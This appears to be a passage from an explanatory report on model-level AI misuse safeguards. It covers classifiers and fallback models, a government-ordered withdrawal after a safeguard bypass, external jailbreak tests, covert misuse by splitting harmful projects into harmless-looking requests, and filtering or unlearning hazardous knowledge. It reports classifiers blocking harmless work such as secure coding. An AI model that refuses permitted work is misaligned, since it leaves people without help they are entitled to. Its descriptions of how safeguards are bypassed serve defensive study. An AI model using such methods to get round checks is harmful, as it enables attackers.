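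With a vetted safe model, this method produced no near-verbatim copies of protected passages, even when the software choosing among the drafts favoured copying. But the stronger model never runs, so the answers can't be better than the safe model's best draft. Writing the drafts also cost about 22 times as much as using Anchored Decoding in one comparison. An airline might accept that for short answers, but a biology tutor would still need a safe model that knows enough biology to teach and too little to help an attacker.

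Other researchers restrict a general model to one subject without proving that it will stay there. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested prompting, fine-tuning and other training methods on three families of models, and found that the models can be made to refuse irrelevant requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) builds a gate using only examples from the permitted subject. The paper acknowledges that the gate may accept some out-of-scope requests, and recommends combining it with other safeguards. As in OffTopicEval, the evidence consists of success rates on the requests the researchers tried.

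Statistical certificates fall between such tests and a guarantee for every prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that there are generally too many possible answers to calculate a model's exact probability of giving a harmful one, so researchers estimate upper and lower limits. These limits can be far apart. *Lumos* (2025) estimated how often two small models would respond safely to ten prompts combined with randomly chosen jailbreaks. For one prompt, the certified range for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's probability of responding safely was 3.75% to 94.74%.

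Even a narrow range would apply only to the kind of prompts in the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) obtains certificates for automated judges of model output, including on a collection of jailbreak attempts. If the mix of prompts changes, the builder has to recompute the certificate with newly labelled examples.

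## What can a model's developer block in all products at once?

Most products need free text and a general-purpose model, so they can't use the designs that come with a guarantee. They depend on *model-level mitigations*, the developer's measures that cover every product built on its model. A developer that controls access to its model can block most dangerous requests in all these products at once. The strongest safeguards of 2026 have held up well against plain requests and widely known jailbreaks, but they also block a lot of harmless work. No developer has shown that its safeguards would stop every jailbreak, and a jailbreak that defeats them could work in every product.

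### Four safeguards and their reach

A developer can train the model to refuse, run safety classifiers around it, monitor accounts over time and reserve some versions for vetted users.

| Safeguard | What the developer has that a product builder lacks | Limit inside another company's product |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Control of the weights | The builder's instructions can weaken refusals |
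| Safety classifiers | Examples of attacks on all its customers | They judge text without knowing who wrote it |
| Account monitoring | Records from many products | Many users may share the builder's account |
| Restricted access | The power to choose who gets the model | The builder decides who uses the product |

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they apply wherever the model runs. Classifiers are separate systems and protect a product only if its requests pass through them. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and offers the model with these classifiers through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An airline that rents Fable 5 from one of these platforms gets the classifiers without building its own.

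A dispute shortly after the release shows why the separation matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model apparently discussing explosives, chemistry and cyber attacks. Anthropic replied that the hacker had only gotten the model to keep talking despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the classifiers. It added that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but screenshots of a model discussing a dangerous subject are also weak evidence that it gave useful help.

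Monitoring can catch misuse that no single message reveals. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the users had already received those answers, so the bans could only prevent further help.

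For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It uses the records to look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and says it won't train models on the records. Business customers had to accept less privacy as a result. Even with such records, a developer may not know which of a product's users sent a message. If thousands of passengers' messages arrive under one airline's account, the developer can't tell whether ten suspicious messages came from one person or ten, unless the airline labels each message with a code for the passenger who sent it.

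According to Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. When people use the model through a product built on it, the developer sees less about its users but can still update, restrict or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer loses most of these powers.

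### One model with two levels of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's strongest models to organisations defending important software.

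Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as developing exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws). When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block such requests completely, it made no progress on the offensive tasks. The people and programs running these tests did not try to evade the safeguards. The results show that a developer can greatly change what every product delivers without changing the model's weights.

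The fallback limits a product's hazard to that of Opus 4.8 but doesn't eliminate it. Opus 4.8 is a capable model, and it answers the requests that Anthropic considers too risky for Fable 5.

Anthropic also looked for a *universal jailbreak*, which makes a model or its safeguards allow a wide range of harmful requests. Participants in an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyber attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. This is strong evidence that the model resists casual misuse, but a determined attacker can invent new methods and continue over many messages.

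Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test with viruses used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Fable 5 therefore passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If a biology tutor were built on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would answer most of its students' questions, but an airline's help desk would rarely be affected.

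### How much harmless work the safety margin blocks

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the *safety margin*. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a classifier that slightly misjudges a dangerous request is still likely to block it. Similarly, a minor jailbreak may only unlock answers to requests within the margin, and those answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

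In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
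| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic puts searches for software flaws in two categories, depending on whether other widely available models can find the flaws. It wants to block searches for flaws those models can't find, but would like to allow searches for flaws they can. This is sensible because it avoids withholding help that attackers can already get elsewhere. But the rule is hard to apply, because the classifier may have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

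Users immediately noticed that the safeguards also blocked harmless requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. The security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so by its own standard those requests should not have been blocked.

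Disease researchers have met the same problem. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Although blocks affect under 5% of sessions on average, people who defend computers or study viruses may therefore encounter them often, while most people never do.

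Restricted access is meant to reduce this burden by letting the developer check an organisation before giving it a less restricted model. At the launch, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. Keeping the cyber safeguards limits what a dishonest or careless biologist could do with the model. However, vetting a company reveals little about the people who use its product if they are anonymous.

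### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

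The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the tasks on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it asked for the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

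Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected to the order on the day it arrived. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a general rule of recalling a model over one of them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

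The comparison with weaker models is a good reason to think this bypass did little harm. It doesn't by itself rule out that the same method could have found harder flaws, although Anthropic reports that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The public technical account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back. A government that learns of a bypass three days after a launch may reasonably want time to find out how far it goes. The case for a pause is stronger than the case for an order that forced Anthropic to cut off every customer.

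Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to that technique. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

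On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, first in Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to bring it back to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

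The withdrawal and the new classifier both affected every product built on Fable 5, whatever its purpose. An airline running its help desk on the model would have lost it because of a problem with finding software flaws. The developer could improve the classifier for all products at once, which no single builder could have done, but builders also had no way to keep Fable 5 running during the withdrawal. The order also depended on each user's nationality, which a developer is unlikely to know when people reach its model through someone else's product.

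### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge whether the Amazon finding was serious. Anthropic responded with a draft scale, on which it is working with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is intended to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

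- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for instance if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0.

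Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same tasks. That agrees with Anthropic's view of the case, but Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, so the rating isn't independent support for that view.

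Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it is less suitable for judging the total danger. If several developers release models with equally harmful capabilities, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, so each jailbreak could receive a low score even though attackers have plenty of help. None of the four points measures how many products a jailbreak works in, either. One that works in a thousand products could get the same score as one that works only in the developer's own chatbot, even though the developer would have more trouble tracing the people who use the first.

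Anthropic has continued to use the same general approach in later models. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is more capable at cyber tasks. It reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than for Opus 5, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. Harmless requests that fall within the deliberate margin may not count, so customers didn't necessarily have fewer harmless requests blocked overall.

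Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes one model that still comes with two levels of safeguards. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field. The June restrictions therefore look more like a lasting way of selling hazardous models than a temporary measure for one launch.

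### What outside testers found

Safeguards differ greatly between developers. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and published the results in May 2026. It compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over several messages.

| Model | Success with one message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
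| Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Across all 15 models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The highest rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on cut the rate to 43.47%. A product builder who leaves reasoning off to save time or money may therefore weaken the model's resistance to attacks without realising it.

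Cisco's test covered many kinds of unwanted content, including hate speech and profanity, so the rates don't measure how often someone could get help with a serious attack. The Claude models in the test also predate Fable 5 and its wider classifiers. Cisco concludes that companies need defences outside the model, such as filters and monitoring. Its results support that advice, although Cisco also sells those defences.

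In July, The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco researchers had gotten information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models, but those figures match Cisco's general test from May and shouldn't be read as failure rates for biological requests. The July finding shows that patient users could get past the safeguards of three leading products, but not how often they would succeed or how much the answers would help them.

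Some developers' safeguards are much weaker. In September 2026, the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor described a test by the security company Mindgard of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Monitor's *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja*, the models gave detailed instructions for biological weapons and assassinations and suggested further dangerous material without being asked. Mindgard also warned that breaking K2.6's safeguards might let hackers run their own code on Moonshot's computers. Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* reports that Moonshot opened an internal investigation. Detailed instructions can be wrong, so the test is better evidence of weak safeguards than of uplift.

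Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese developer. Attackers with little skill got past them in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including biological threats and cyber attacks. Every builder that uses such a model gets very little protection from the model's developer.

Hackers' chat logs suggest that stronger safeguards also fail in practice. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models to develop attacks and find flaws, and they easily bypassed the safeguards. Some worked through Cursor, a coding product that offers models from several developers. The logs come only from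 hackers who exposed them by mistake, so we can't tell from them how many others the safeguards stopped. But they confirm that attackers use coding products built on closed models.

### Harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests

An attacker may split a harmful project into requests that each appear harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies this tactic. Neither a trained refusal nor a classifier that checks one message at a time is well suited to stopping it.

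To measure it, the researchers needed questions that strong models could answer but would refuse, and that weak models without safeguards couldn't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. They defined the misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that a weak model completes alone.

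When the researchers asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all the rest. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting made less difference for models that refused less often when asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly and 82.0% when the questions were split, slightly less than with the best jailbreak.

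Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so the 50.6% overstates what GPT-5 contributed. The weak model scored close to random guessing, partly because the researchers had selected questions that such models get wrong. The test shows that splitting can extract knowledge a model would otherwise withhold, but not how often the method would work for a real project, which involves much more than answering multiple-choice questions.

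Brown and colleagues then tested whether a developer could detect the split requests. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, one at a time | Split requests, one at a time | Split requests, by user |
|---|---|---|---|
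| Llama-Guard-3-8B, unaltered | 0.71 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on similar attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | Not reported | 0.71 | 0.86 |

In the last column, the detector reviewed up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious requests together. The larger model improved much more than the smaller one, probably because it was better at recognising patterns across many requests. But Brown and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to this defence can still cause many more false alarms.

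Even an AUC of 0.86 would be too low for banning users automatically. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and the detector's scores for attackers and for others form bell curves of equal width. If the developer let the detector flag 10% of innocent users, it would catch about 60 attackers and flag nearly 100,000 innocent people. The detector could help choose which accounts to examine more closely, but other systems or human reviewers would have to do most of the work of telling attackers from innocent users.

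The method also requires the developer to link all of a person's requests, even across separate conversations. That is feasible in the developer's own chatbot, where people log in, but harder when an attacker uses several accounts or several companies' products. An airline could identify a passenger but would see only the requests sent to its own help desk. The developer could see requests from many products but might not know that they came from the same person. If the attacker also used another developer's model, neither developer would have the full record. The operator who turned to other companies' models with requests that Claude had refused was already working in a similar way.

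### After a universal jailbreak

Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models. The strongest jailbreak barely reduced the accuracy of the best model Zhu and colleagues tested, so the remaining defence is to notice the attack and respond quickly.

A developer can search its stored records for a jailbreak, close the accounts that used it and train a classifier to block it. Anthropic has started a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most serious cases, it promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic can also withdraw the model, as it did in June, and send customers to a weaker one.

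These measures work best against attacks that take a long time or need many requests. Anthropic's stated aim is to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company can catch attackers before they use the jailbreak widely. A criminal who wants to break into hundreds of companies has to keep using the model, so closing the account partway through prevents some of the harm. But someone seeking one missing piece of expertise for a biological weapon might need only a few answers and could stop before anyone reviewed the records.

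Until the developer fixes it, a universal jailbreak may work in every product that relies on the developer's safeguards. The help desk with 64 fixed replies would remain safe, but one that answers in free text would have only the airline's own protections. A topic filter that runs on different software might still stop the attacker, but an instruction in the system prompt would depend on the model that the attacker has learned to control.

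## Can the capability be left out of the model?

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would make every product built on it safer, including products that answer in free text. Experiments show that a developer can keep most knowledge of a scientific subject out of a small model with little visible damage to its other abilities. But anyone with the weights and suitable data can restore that knowledge cheaply. And when the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce a large model's hacking skill, most of it remained.

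### Filtering and unlearning

*Data filtering* removes hazardous material from the training data so the model never learns from it. The developer has to decide what counts as hazardous and find it among hundreds of millions of documents. If the filter misses something important, the developer may have to train the model again, which is very expensive.

*Unlearning* starts with a finished model. The developer collects a *forget set*, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a *retain set* of material the model should still handle well. The developer then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget set while preserving its performance on the retain set. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern and keeps its activity on the retain set steady. Another, *circuit breaking*, pushes the activity on the forget set away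 from its original direction.

Researchers judge both approaches the same way. Scores on the unwanted subject should fall, ideally to the level of guessing, while scores on other subjects stay the same. They then retrain the model on the unwanted subject and measure how much training it needs to match a model that never lost the knowledge. If the knowledge returns almost at once, the method probably only hid it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues call this *suppression* rather than *removal* in *Position* (2026), and note that unlearning may leave traces from which the knowledge can return.

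### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology terms, and the researchers dropped all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the total, from the main part of training. For a shorter final stage, they compared this strict filter, which dropped 9.36% of documents, with a lighter one that used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless and dropped only 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

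To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

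The researchers had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the original test. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, however, lowered multiple-choice scores even further. The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

Filtering had a much larger advantage when the researchers retrained the models. It held up through as many as 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of training on the unwanted subject, more than ten times as long as unlearning. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on general encyclopedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge. An airline that fine-tuned a model on its old letters to passengers could therefore undo the developer's unlearning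 without knowing it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the training text. This didn't help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model. It doesn't show what filtering would do to a leading model, because the models tested were weak even for their size and hadn't been trained as chatbots. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of the help that someone planning an attack would need. Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful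 answers.

Some leading developers also report filtering their training data. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none of them had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, so product builders had little basis for judging how much protection the filtering gave.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that drops only whole documents can miss short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving related knowledge of biology.

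Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology and lost none in unrelated subjects.

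A model without knowledge of a subject might answer questions about it with confident nonsense instead of refusing. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

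Their comparison with unlearning was less one-sided than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. For the largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so neither gives a general figure for how much more text it takes to undo filtering than unlearning.

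### The price of putting knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on biology models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually release such models with open weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

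One test compared the models' predictions of mutations' effects with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore prevented most of the improvement from increasing model size on viral proteins, but almost none of it on other proteins.

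The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model recovered almost all its lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

How well filtering protects a model that people can retrain therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get. The protein sequences were largely public. For text about biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. They concede that 300 million tokens isn't much, and it is less than 0.1% of what their models originally learned from. But "The WMDP Benchmark" reports spending more than $200,000 on its tests and datasets, which are fairly harmless. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, since that would require people who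 could recognise it.

It isn't clear how these results would change for much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Both later studies found that filtering has more effect as models grow, but their results on retraining differ. Larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training, while the larger models in Rathi and Radford's study needed less.

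### Models that anyone can download

Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model can leave out the developer's safety classifiers, and researchers have repeatedly found that further training can remove a model's refusals at little cost. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights is therefore the only control that can last after release, and it lasts only until someone adds that knowledge back.

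Passengers using an airline's help desk can't retrain the model behind it, even if the model's weights are public. If the developer has left the dangerous knowledge out, passengers can't extract it from the weights with any prompt, so the first premise of the pass-through argument is false for that knowledge. Filtering may therefore protect a product well even if it does little to stop a skilled group that downloads and retrains the model.

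If a downloadable model still contains the hazardous knowledge, an attacker could get it from the model directly instead of through the airline's help desk. The help desk then adds little to the danger, except for attackers who can't run the model themselves. That may include many people, since a model with trillions of parameters needs expensive hardware.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Moonshot had first tried to reduce the model's hacking skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

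Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a broad collection of text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

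The company then measured the result on an internal test that gave the model three attempts at each task to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
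| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material from training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained with that material had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it lowered the score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain.

A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on abilities that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting how it will handle unusual input and trying again after a failed attempt. General programming practice would improve all of these abilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing hacking skill altogether would probably mean giving up much of this programming ability.

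General programming may not explain the whole gain. Moonshot's search may have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. *Deep Ignorance* tested a more thorough method, filtering the training data from the start.

K3's results suggest that skill at programming doesn't automatically make a model good at hacking. TechInformed reports that, in a government evaluation, K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable comparison models solved an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. This explanation assumes that Moonshot copied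 Claude's answers, as the US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges.

If the explanation is right, missing data left a gap in K3's abilities. Yet K3.1 Pro scored far higher than K3 on Moonshot's test after more general training, without the security material. Leaving out data may therefore do more to delay a skill like hacking than to prevent it.

The cuts may still have been worthwhile. By Moonshot's figures, the released model is slightly worse at exploiting flaws than DeepSeek's, while the version trained with the security material would have been better, so the cuts reduced what attackers gained from the release. Moonshot also argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This defence is weaker, because the developers of closed models can block hacking requests and Moonshot can't block them in a downloaded copy. Its argument that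 open models help organisations check old and neglected software is stronger, since that work needs the same skill attackers use.

### Facts supplied in the conversation

A model can use information that it didn't learn in training if a search tool retrieves it or a user includes it in a message. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts to answer alone but trivial with the summary of a particular paper. Models trained on filtered data did well when they received the summary.

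Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such text, so it could make up for this weakness of filtering. The two together gave the best overall protection, but every defence in the study failed against a combination of retraining and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may offer limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. The computer-based trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because novices in the trial gained a great deal from a model's help with public information. A filtered model with strong general reasoning might still give some of that help.

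The same weakness could be useful to a developer that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping sensitive knowledge out of the model and in a separate database, which the developer would connect only for trusted users. The airline's product would run on the model alone, while a vetted vaccine laboratory would also get access to the database.

### Knowledge with legitimate uses

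A biology tutor needs a model that knows virology. Developers can try to filter out only the most dangerous parts, but the boundary is hard to draw. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A model with so little understanding of a subject would be hard to train to answer some questions about it and refuse others.

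Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach that may suit this problem better. The developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters during training, then deletes that part from the public version. One round of training therefore produces both a complete model for trusted users and a public model that lacks the sensitive knowledge. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, differ only in their safeguards.

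### Rebuilding what the developer removed

Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a capable model might work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless facts left in its training data. The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues give some evidence against this. When they removed only some virus families from the data, the model performed worse mainly on those families, even though it had learned from related ones. They conclude that their models depended on data from each family and didn't readily generalise from others.

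Those models didn't reason in words, however, and the language models in the filtering experiments were too small to reason well. In Anthropic's work with gene therapy viruses, general models that weren't trained for the task outdid specialised ones. Anthropic had not removed virology from those models, so this doesn't show that they could rebuild missing knowledge. But it suggests that some biological skills can grow out of general ability, as hacking can. If so, filtering may become less effective as models get better at reasoning.

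### Capability control as a separate goal

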